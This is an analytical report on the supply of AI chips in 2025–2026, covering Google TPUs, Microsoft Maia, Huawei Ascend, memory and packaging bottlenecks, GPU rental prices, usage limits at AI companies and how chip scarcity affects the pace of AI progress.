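The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. TechSpot's suggestion that Google could match Nvidia by 2028 relies on such a count, Fubon's forecast that Nvidia will ship 12.4 million data-centre GPUs that year. Epoch AI counts an Ironwood as about 2.3 H100s and a B200 as about 2.5. Fubon expects Nvidia to ship 8.2 million GPUs in 2026. If each were only as powerful as a B200, they would equal about 20 million H100s, compared with 9 million to 10 million for 4 million to 4.3 million Ironwoods. Google still had the most AI computing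 power of any company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, because it keeps most of its TPUs, while Nvidia sells its GPUs to many customers.

### Did shortages cost Google any TPUs?

Shortages of packaging and memory are probably limiting Google's TPU output in 2026, though by how much is uncertain. As early as December 2025, Liu and Chen warned of both constraints in *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production*. Wccftech reported that Fubon expected fewer TPUs in 2026 than most analysts did, mainly because of packaging. Rallies, an investor news feed, claims in *Google Slashes 2026 TPU Target 25% Due to Taiwan Semiconductor CoWoS Bottleneck* that Google lowered its 2026 target from 4 million to 3 million. It cites unnamed industry reports, so the figure needs better confirmation.

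If it is right, Google lost up to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Even so, 3 million would be 50% more than the roughly 2 million that analysts had forecast before they raised their estimates. The world lost much less than Google did, because TSMC's packaging lines packaged someone else's chips instead.

Google is trying to get around the bottleneck. It plans to use Intel's EMIB packaging for its next TPU and to have Samsung make some of the wafers, according to reports cited in *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners* (Liu, 2026). TechSpot mentions reports that Intel already has orders for millions of TPUs. Samsung's wafers could matter more than Intel's packaging, since extra packaging helps little without extra dies.

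### TPUs for other companies

Google used to only rent out access to its TPUs. It now also sells complete systems to customers and supplies TPUs to a cloud company it owns jointly with the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to that growth, reported Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*.

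The most important customer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a deal for up to one million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity. The Next Web values the first 400,000 Ironwoods at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for the chip alone. The difference covers the rest of the rack and Google's profit.

Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc. If a gigawatt powers about a million Ironwoods, as the Anthropic deal suggests, the 2027 sales would be around 3 million chips. That would be between a third and two-thirds of all TPUs made that year, depending on which production forecast is right. Newer TPUs will probably draw more power per chip, so the number sold may be lower.

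Cost gives customers a good reason to buy Google's Ironwood chips. In a SemiAnalysis comparison, producing a million tokens (fragments of words) at 100 tokens a second for each user cost about $0.18 on Ironwood, $0.22 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.28 on the B300. Ironwood produces fewer tokens per hour than the Nvidia chips but costs less per hour to run. The lower cost doesn't ease the chip shortage, which depends on how much work the world gets from each wafer and memory stack.

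### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft's accelerators have taken much longer to reach volume.

- **November 2023:** Microsoft launched its first Maia chip.
- **June 2025:** The Information reported that the successor would be at least six months late, which moved volume production from 2025 to 2026.
- **January 2026:** Microsoft introduced that successor, Maia 200, made on TSMC's 3-nanometre node, and said it was already running in a data centre in Iowa.
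- **August 2026:** Microsoft was preparing to unveil Maia 300 and asking TSMC for enough capacity to make more than 300,000 chips in 2027, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia*.
- **October 2026:** Microsoft said it would deploy several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and make them its main system for running AI models, according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026).

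The Information attributed the 2025 delay to unplanned design changes, too few staff and high turnover. These problems make each other worse, because a late change to one part of a chip forces engineers to recheck the parts connected to it. If the people who designed those parts have left, their replacements first have to learn how those parts work. Microsoft did not yet have a finished design to send to TSMC, so the supply problems that slowed Blackwell had not affected its chip.

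There were 26 months between the first two Maia chips. In the same period Google released the v5p, the v6e and Ironwood.

Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know how many Maia chips exist. Epoch AI says only that Microsoft has deployed them "to some degree". It estimates that the accelerator families missing from its count, including Maia, together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Microsoft has trailed Google and Amazon in scaling up its own chips, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Microsoft eyes September launch for Maia 300 AI chip*.

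Microsoft's plans for 2027 are ambitious by comparison, but the number of chips does not quite match the amount of power. Two gigawatts spread over 300,000 chips is 6.7 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its accelerators, so each Maia would need to draw 3.3 kilowatts, almost three times as much as a B200. Microsoft will more likely need several years or far more than 300,000 chips to reach several gigawatts.

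TSMC could fit in 300,000 Maia 300 chips fairly easily, although another customer would want the same wafers. If each chip takes as much silicon as an Ironwood, they would need about 22,000 wafers, or 1% of a year's production at the 3-nanometre capacity TSMC expects to have by the end of 2026.

### Why a first ramp takes longer

A designer's first accelerators need new software as well as new silicon. Engineers have to write a compiler, which translates an AI model into instructions for the chip. They then tune the most common calculations by hand, because a poorly tuned chip may run at a fraction of its advertised speed. They also have to check that models answer as well as before, since chips can round numbers differently. Then they connect thousands of chips and run them for weeks to find rare faults.

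Customers then test the chip on their own models. Most have years of software written for Nvidia's GPUs, and moving it takes engineering time that they could spend on their products. They will move it only if they expect the new chip to be available in large numbers, but the designer would like orders before it pays for that many chips.

Testing can delay a ramp more than it seems, because production takes so long. Suppose the first working chips arrive in January and testing takes six months. A designer that waits for the results before ordering wafers gets its first production units between December and February. One that orders in January gets them between June and August, but has to scrap half a year's wafers if the tests reveal a serious fault.

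An experienced designer can take this risk more safely. Google knows most of its software will run on the next TPU, and it has enough work of its own to keep the chips busy even if outside customers are slow to adopt them. Microsoft also has plenty of work for Maia, such as running the AI features in its office software. Microsoft says it went from the first Maia 200 silicon to a working rack in less than half the usual time. If so, much of the delay came before the chip existed, and Maia 300 could reach volume much faster.

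### Huawei's Ascend

Huawei makes China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. The 910B has one logic die, and the newer 910C has two in one package. Epoch AI's best estimate is that Huawei produced about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, then 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025. Other estimates for 2025 collected by Epoch AI vary widely.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
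| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |

SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's totals differ by only 15%. But a 910C needs twice as much silicon, so SemiAnalysis's figures require 39% more logic dies, 1.46 million compared with Bernstein's 1.05 million. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis more because its work is much more detailed. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China.

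Huawei got many of its logic dies from TSMC, despite American restrictions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for companies secretly acting for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that all the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 needed about 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have supplied them all. SMIC, China's largest foundry, certainly made some, so Huawei probably entered 2026 with some of TSMC's dies unused. Huawei's output in those two years is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

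SMIC does not publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's AI chips had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it prints the finest layers in several passes with older machines. Each pass takes time and can introduce faults.

An Ascend die measures about 6.7 square centimetres, and a wafer has room for about 80. At a yield of 40%, SMIC gets 32 good dies, enough for 16 910Cs before any losses in packaging. To make 600,000 910Cs a year it would need

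600,000 ÷ 16 = 37,500 wafers

or about 3,100 a month. At 20% it would need 6,250. TSMC, by comparison, expects to make 180,000 3-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026. Poor yields make Ascends expensive, but SMIC could still produce them in large numbers if it gave them enough of its capacity. Memory is harder to replace.

**Foreign memory.** Of the HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the American export controls of December 2024, an estimated 7 million stacks came from Samsung in that month alone. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C eight, so Huawei's estimated production in 2025 took

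200,000 × 4 + 600,000 × 8 = 5.6 million stacks

If Huawei had received all of the December shipment, it would last 15 months at that rate, until about the end of March 2026. Earlier purchases would make the supply last longer, and purchases by other Chinese companies would shorten it.

China's memory makers are having a record year, but none of them produces HBM in volume yet, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei is shipping accelerators with its own HBM but has not said who makes it. In early December 2026, it presented its future Ascend 960DT to prospective customers and asked them to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026), which suggests that Huawei lacks a reliable source of memory.

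Huawei's researchers plan to describe a new kind of HBM at a chip-design conference in February 2027. It has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, so each line can run at half the speed and still deliver the same bandwidth. That would suit a memory maker that cannot match the fastest Korean chips. The design has five layers, which Huawei joins as whole wafers before cutting them into stacks. With this method it cannot discard bad dies first, as other HBM makers do. If 90% of the dies on each wafer are good, only

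0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the stacks will work, before counting any faults in the joints. Huawei could add spare circuits to rescue some of the rest. But a conference paper is a long way from volume production, and the wide interface does nothing to increase the number of gigabytes that Chinese factories can make.

### How many Ascends in 2026?

There is no good estimate yet of Huawei's 910C output in 2026. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double it, from about 300,000 to 600,000. If Epoch AI is right about 2025, Huawei had already reached 600,000, and the plan would mean no growth. If Huawei instead doubled output from 600,000 to 1.2 million, it would need 9.6 million stacks of memory for the 910C alone.

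Chinese AI chips have enough demand. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Chinese companies, led by Huawei and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon, were on course to take a much larger share of China's market for AI servers. According to the Russian news site CNews, Chinese designers raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50% within two months in the summer of 2026, partly because foreign memory had become so expensive. Their accelerators are evidently still exposed to the worldwide memory shortage.

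Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main accelerator in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, and was aiming for 500,000 chips of all kinds in 2026. It also relies on SMIC, and its main accelerator needs 80 gigabytes of HBM. If Cambricon's output grows as planned, some of the growth will use SMIC capacity and HBM that Huawei would otherwise have used.

### Who gets the wafers and the memory

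Outside China, another chip designer mostly changes who gets the accelerators. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC the "kingmaker" among its customers. They expected that for two years TSMC would be unable to add enough 3-nanometre capacity to meet demand, so a company could get more wafers only if another gave some up.

Their figures also show what happens to total computing power when wafers move between designers. The 109,000 wafers that would make 1.5 million Ironwoods could instead make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Ironwoods would provide

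1.5 million × 2.3 = 3.45 million H100-equivalents

If a Rubin is twice as powerful as a B200, the Rubins would provide

0.7 million × 5 = 3.5 million

which is almost the same. Nvidia claims a fourfold advantage for some training work, and in that case the Rubins would provide twice as much computing power as the Ironwoods. These figures come from paper specifications, and Google's eighth generation would be a fairer match for Rubin. But they give no reason to expect that the world would get more computing power if TSMC favoured Google.

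The result is similar for memory. The Ironwoods would need 43% more gigabytes of HBM than the Rubins, but the difference in wafers would be much smaller. Rubin's HBM4 takes nearly four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, while Ironwood's older HBM takes about three times as many.

Nvidia still has the strongest position, with huge purchase commitments and, together with Apple, the largest share of TSMC's advanced capacity. But its rivals are gaining. Google's orders now regularly make it one of suppliers' three largest customers, according to DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026). Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. Nvidia could still get more chips with a smaller share if total capacity grows.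 For example, if CoWoS capacity grows from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month and Nvidia's share falls from 60% to 55% (the shares are invented), Nvidia gets 41% more packaging.

Google and Microsoft can add to the supply of accelerators. Google could do so by giving Samsung the wafer orders that TSMC has no room for, provided there is enough memory for the extra chips. Large orders from several customers also make it less risky for suppliers to build new factories. In 2026 and 2027, however, the memory still has to come from the same three companies.

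Nvidia and Google do not use SMIC's wafers, so each Ascend with a Chinese logic die adds to the world's supply without taking a wafer from TSMC. The addition is still small. Epoch AI puts all of Huawei's 2025 output at about 530,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 5% of the more than 10 million that the leading designers sold that year, and much of it probably contained TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory. Nvidia had more computing power than that in inventory at the end of 2025. It held about 700,000 H200s, probably meant for Chinese customers once exports were approved, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. Huawei's contribution could grow a great deal if Chinese companies learn to make HBM in volume. They could sell it even at yields that would bankrupt a Korean supplier, because their customers have few other places to buy.

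## How scarce chips limit the computing power AI companies can use

At the end of 2025, Google owned accelerators equivalent to about 5 million H100s, but only about 3.4 million H100-equivalents were running, according to median estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The rest were probably in transit, in storage or partly installed. The computing power AI companies can use therefore depends on data centres as well as chip factories.

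### From a shipped chip to a running one

Manufacturers build the accelerators into servers or racks, test them, and deliver them to a data centre, which must have enough electricity and cooling ready. Technicians then connect the servers to one another and run test jobs to find faults, because a single bad link can hold up a training job that uses thousands of chips.

Companies rarely publish times for each step. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, once took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it, but had cut that to weeks by late 2025. Large cloud companies took about a month to bring Nvidia's Vera Rubin into production. Overheating delayed many installations of early Blackwell racks by months after the cloud companies had received them.

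At the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour, a 13-week delay costs about $5,100 in lost rent per H100, or more than $500 million for 100,000 of them.

Epoch AI assumes that chips take between half a quarter and two quarters to go from sale to operation, with a median of about one quarter, though it warns that detailed evidence is lacking. Adding the 23 to 32 weeks of production gives roughly 30 to 58 weeks from blank wafer to running accelerator.

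The faster a company's fleet grows, the more of it is waiting at any moment. If the fleet grows by a factor g each year and every chip waits L years, the running share is g^(−L). Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, so a wait of one quarter gives

3.7^(−0.25) ≈ 72%

which is close to Epoch AI's 69%. Google therefore need not have had any unusual trouble installing its chips.

These times assume that a building is ready. Otherwise, the wait depends on construction. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had the first 110,000 GPUs at its Colossus 2 site running by October 2025 and the next 110,000 by April 2026. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts of computing capacity will only start to deliver in 2027.

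Renting a finished data centre is much quicker. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's older site, Colossus 1, and expected to have access to the site's 220,000 GPUs within the month. The deal added nothing to the world's installed compute, because the capacity came from SpaceX's own AI lab.

### Fast growth and still too little

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power available to the five leading AI developers, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

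| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,740 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,580 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 5.7× |
| Meta's AI lab | 248 | 996 | 4.0× |
| SpaceX's AI lab | 203 | 635 | 3.1× |

The figures for Google and Meta are especially rough because neither company publishes how much computing power its AI lab gets. Still, the five together had about four times as much computing power as a year earlier, but several ran short.

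Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Newly ordered accelerators could not arrive that quickly, so Anthropic had to serve its new customers with chips that it or someone else had ordered long before.

### How AI companies rationed computing power

- **27 February 2025:** OpenAI released its GPT-4.5 model only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and to developers. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs" and would add tens of thousands the following week, then extend the model to a cheaper plan.
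- **27 March 2025:** Altman announced temporary limits on ChatGPT's popular new image generator, writing that "our GPUs are melting".
- **November 2025:** Google limited free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).
- **Spring 2026:** OpenAI dropped its video model, Sora, partly to free computing power, and set daily limits for subscribers on its Plus plan. Anthropic tightened limits between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays.
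- **April 2026:** Anthropic said its growth placed "an inevitable strain on our infrastructure" and had made Claude less reliable, especially at peak hours.
- **May 2026:** Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction for its coding agent, Claude Code, and doubled the amount subscribers could use in five hours. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* credits Colossus 1 and other recent deals.
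- **June 2026:** Google had reportedly limited Meta's use of Gemini because it lacked capacity, which delayed some of Meta's projects, according to Curry (2026), in *Google Limits Meta's Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*.
- **August 2026:** Anthropic warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks, as Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, reported. OpenAI brought back a five-hour cap that it had dropped earlier in the summer, according to The AI Downside's *'Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments'* (2026).
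- **14 September 2026:** Anthropic replaced a temporary 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits with a permanent 25% one. The notice quoted by Reece (2026) put the resulting cut at 17% and gave no reason for it.

Altman blamed a shortage of GPUs both times in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic mostly referred to "infrastructure", "capacity" or "compute", which can mean chips or the buildings and electricity they need. Usage limits can also control costs, because a heavy user on a flat monthly fee may cost the company more than they pay. The best evidence that Anthropic's limits depended on its computing power is that it raised them as soon as it had secured more.

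In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to a select group of large firms, citing the security risks of its hacking abilities. Rivals suggested that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model more widely, and OpenAI's revenue chief called its failure to secure enough a "strategic misstep", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had described Mythos as "a large, compute-intensive model" in an unpublished post that it accidentally made public, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Both explanations could be true, but there is no public evidence that more chips would have led to a wider release.

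Anthropic's shortage was partly a financial choice. Developers must often commit to computing power before they know how many customers they will have. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and he would rather lose some customers for a while than risk bankruptcy. OpenAI had bought more aggressively, and when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

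Anthropic has since become much less cautious. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's article *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its October prospectus listed $542 billion to $567 billion of future commitments, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A November version put compute commitments at roughly $895 billion, according to the analyst Nick Patience, though the two totals may not cover the same contracts. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

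Anthropic also warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its computing power, compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". It has therefore begun leasing data centres through other partners, for $125.2 billion over five years.

### What the rent of an old chip shows

The H100 has been on sale since 2022, so its rental price is a useful test of scarcity. The figures below are for one-year contracts. The first two come from Epoch AI and the rest from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

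| Date | H100 rent, $ per hour |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 3 |
| 2024 | just over 2 |
| October 2025 | 1.70 |
| Late January 2026 | just over 2 |
| March 2026 | 2.35 |

An old chip normally gets cheaper when a better one arrives, because renters pay for the work a chip can do. In August 2025 a Blackwell GPU in a 72-GPU rack cost about $3.30 an hour on a three-year contract. On paper it did 2.53 times as much work as an H100, so an H100 should have cost

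$3.30 ÷ 2.53 ≈ $1.30

which is what SemiAnalysis's survey found. Most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall further as more Blackwells came into use. Instead they rose 38% in about five months, so renters evidently could not get enough Blackwells at the old price.

The worldwide memory shortage also contributed to the scarcity. Server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI developers renewed their leases on H100s, in some cases until 2028, so few came back onto the market. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left.

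SemiAnalysis sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, so it may benefit when buyers feel rushed. Other evidence also suggests that rents are rising, but it is weaker. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median posted price for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, though the mix of chips and providers changed over that period. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 rates by about 17% in October, according to a news item on Kavout's page *Why are NVIDIA H100 GPU rental prices surging by 40%*.

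Google's deal with SpaceX is more striking. From October 2026 Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells. With 730 hours in a month, that comes to

$920,000,000 ÷ (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.50 per GPU-hour

or about three times what Blackwells cost on long contracts in August 2025. The contract may be shorter and include other services, but Google, which had more AI computing power than any other company, would hardly pay so much if it could quickly install enough chips of its own.

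The price of renting an H100 covers a building, electricity and a network as well as the chip. A shortage of any of these would raise the price, so high rents don't prove that chips are the scarce part.

### Is power the real limit?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in late 2025 that power had become a bigger problem than chip supply. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* reported his warning that a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and his statement that Microsoft lacked "warm shells". Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains that these are empty data centres with power and water already connected. Part of Microsoft's problem was therefore finishing buildings in places where electricity was available.

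In spring 2026, the head of a cloud company told the Wall Street Journal that all the power available through 2026 was already "spoken for", according to Tech Brew. SemiAnalysis reported rising prices for data-centre space and for the gas turbines that can power it. A delay in finishing a data centre can leave many chips idle, since 100 megawatts is enough for about 48,000 B300-generation GPUs by SemiAnalysis's figures.

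But many companies are renewing their H100 leases, which suggests that electricity was not the main limit everywhere. By Epoch AI's figures, a Blackwell in a 72-GPU rack provides about 76% more computing power per watt than an H100, counting the whole server. A company with plenty of Blackwells and too little electricity would therefore want to switch off its H100s and use their electricity for Blackwells. This evidence is only moderately strong, because an air-cooled hall built for H100s can't take the newer racks without major changes.

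Nvidia's sales are also evidence against a severe worldwide shortage of power. Epoch AI points out that customers who keep failing to install their chips eventually have to buy fewer, yet Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue roughly doubled in the year after Nadella's remarks. Higher prices explain some of that growth, and customers may have stockpiled chips to keep their place in the queue. They could not do so for long, however, because idle chips cost money and soon lose value as newer ones come out.

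Chips and the memory inside them were therefore probably a tighter limit than power for the industry as a whole in 2026, although power shortages delayed some individual sites.

### Different shortages in different places

Companies buy chips and data centres under separate contracts, often years ahead, and either can arrive late. In late 2025 Microsoft had chips but lacked finished buildings. SpaceX had both and rented some to rivals. Smaller cloud companies may have both a customer and a supplier and still fail to deliver. Patience reported in November 2026 that Anthropic could cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda had missed a deadline for a lease. Another contract, with Nscale, was worth up to $44.6 billion but depended on financing that nobody had yet found.

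The location of chips also affects who can use them. Anthropic says that customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need their data processed in their own region, so a European bank may be unable to use spare GPUs in Memphis. In China, chips are more likely to be the main limit because of export controls and the lack of domestic HBM.

### Training, experiments and customers

AI developers divide their computing power among training new models, running research experiments and serving users. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research and training in 2025, and Anthropic spent more than half. At the larger technology companies, AI labs also compete for chips with the company's other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind and its models used about 46% of Google's running accelerators (range 32% to 67%). Meta's AI lab got about half of Meta's accelerators,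 while the company used much of the rest to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

Developers can delay some of these uses longer than others. Users expect answers within seconds. A large training run can pause and resume from saved progress, but every pause leaves thousands of chips idle unless the developer has another job ready for them. Small experiments are the easiest to postpone until night. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source cited by Axios.

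Peak-hour limits on customers can therefore free computing power for training at all hours. Suppose a developer has 1 million accelerators, and its customers need 600,000 of them on weekday mornings and 300,000 at night (the numbers are invented). If it reserves 600,000 for customers, a training run that continues day and night can use the other 400,000. If it limits customers to 500,000 in the mornings, the training run can use 500,000. The run then has 25% more computing power around the clock, while the limits affect customers for only a few hours a day.

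Developers cannot always move chips freely between uses. SemiAnalysis says that some large models run best on the newest 72-GPU racks, while H100s can still be the better value for training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run other developers' models for their own cloud customers, on chips those developers may not control.

When computing power ran short, developers usually protected their highest-paying customers. Google restricted free users of Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Large customers were sometimes affected too, as Meta was with Gemini. According to Patience, the research firm Futurum found in November 2026 that usage limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude, 37% of those using ChatGPT and 32% of those using Gemini. The survey also counted the normal limits of each plan, so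 some of these companies could probably have avoided the problem by paying more.

Cuts to research are harder to see from outside, because a company must tell its customers about a new limit but can cancel an experiment without telling anyone. OpenAI did not sacrifice research to meet all the demand for its products. About half of its spending on computing power still went to research and training in the year when Altman said it was out of GPUs.

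## What chip supply implies for the pace of AI progress

When computing power runs short, AI companies usually limit their customers before they cut research, so a shortage can cause months of usage limits without delaying the next model by much. The argument that scarce chips also slow AI progress has four steps:

1. AI models become more capable as their developers use more compute.
2. Developers get more compute mainly by installing new chips.
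3. Chip output cannot grow as fast as demand.
4. The supply of chips therefore slows the growth of capability.

The first three steps are mostly right, and the fourth follows from them. But the slowdown is smaller than one would expect from the shortage alone, because models also improve through better algorithms. It is hard to tell how much smaller, since published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of twenty.

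### Does capability grow with compute?

Researchers can test directly whether more compute improves a model by training the same design at several sizes. Its errors fall in a regular way as compute rises. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* adds that training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better models. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because the companies that bought more chips also hired more researchers and collected better data.

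The gains are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability. Better algorithms work like extra compute, because they let a developer reach the same result with fewer calculations. If C is compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, a simple model is

capability = k × ln(C × A) + constant

where k is a fixed number. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, capability rises by k × (ln c + ln a) a year. With a = 3, cutting c from 4 to 2 makes the yearly gain 28% smaller.

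AI progress can speed up while growth in chip supply slows, as has happened recently. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the index has risen faster since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above even that faster trend. Meanwhile, the growth of new computing capacity fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. The leading developers' own compute was still growing about fourfold a year, so this doesn't refute the first step. But anyone forecasting capability from chip sales alone would have wrongly expected progress to slow.

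### Where new compute comes from

The growth rate of compute depends on what one counts. The table gives Epoch AI's measurements, as yearly factors.

| What grows | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| World total from AI chips | 3.3× | since 2022 |
| World total, most recent year | 2.6× | to late 2026 |
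| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the training figure. The figure for single data centres comes from a record that Epoch AI found to be doubling every seven months.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. If training budgets stopped rising, training compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

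New chips also make up most of the world's stock at any time. If the total grew 2.6-fold in a year, then 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or 62%, of it was less than a year old. The second step is therefore sound for the world as a whole, but a single company can also get chips by taking them from someone else.

### Demand for AI and the supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to measure the gap between supply and demand in tokens. It models how fast Nvidia's Blackwell racks could run a large open model, then adjusts the result to match real tests. Blackwell GPUs made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending mainly on how much text the model had to read for each request. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

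The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them whether there was a shortage at that date. But Epoch AI estimates that demand at current prices grows about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve a given model grows 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. In Epoch AI's middle case, supply is 6 billion tokens a second. If demand was 4 billion at the end of 2025, it would have overtaken supply in May 2026. If it was 1 billion, it would overtake supply in the late summer of 2027.

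Other measures of demand have grown even faster. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion two years later, according to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026). That is a 330-fold increase, or about 18-fold a year. But a token from a small model that summarises search results needs far less computing power than one from a large coding agent, so token counts exaggerate the growth in demand for chips.

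If computing capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, AI use cannot grow tenfold a year unless each use takes less computing power. When demand exceeds capacity, prices rise until some customers give up or switch to a smaller model. Epoch AI expects this to affect customers less than it might seem, because small models soon match the abilities of today's large ones. The shortage mainly limits how many people can use the best models. It slows the development of new models only if customers take chips that researchers would have used, and customers' payments also fund more chips.

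### Taking a larger share

When the total supply of AI compute grows slowly, developers can still expand faster by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI had between 10% and 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably had less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the top two developers start with a combined 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five.

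That leaves the leading developers several years of fast growth even if suppliers disappoint. They would run out of room sooner if the total kept growing only 2.6-fold, as in the latest year. The top two would then reach 100% after

ln 5 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 3.7 years

or in the autumn of 2029, and in practice growth would slow well before that. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth at that point would take more than a doubling of capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

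A company can also move chips from serving customers to training and research. If the share of its compute used for training and research rises from half to three-quarters, that work gets 1.5 times as much compute. The company would get the same increase by waiting three and a half months if its total compute were growing fourfold a year, or seven months if it were doubling each year. It can make this shift only once, and doing so gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips.

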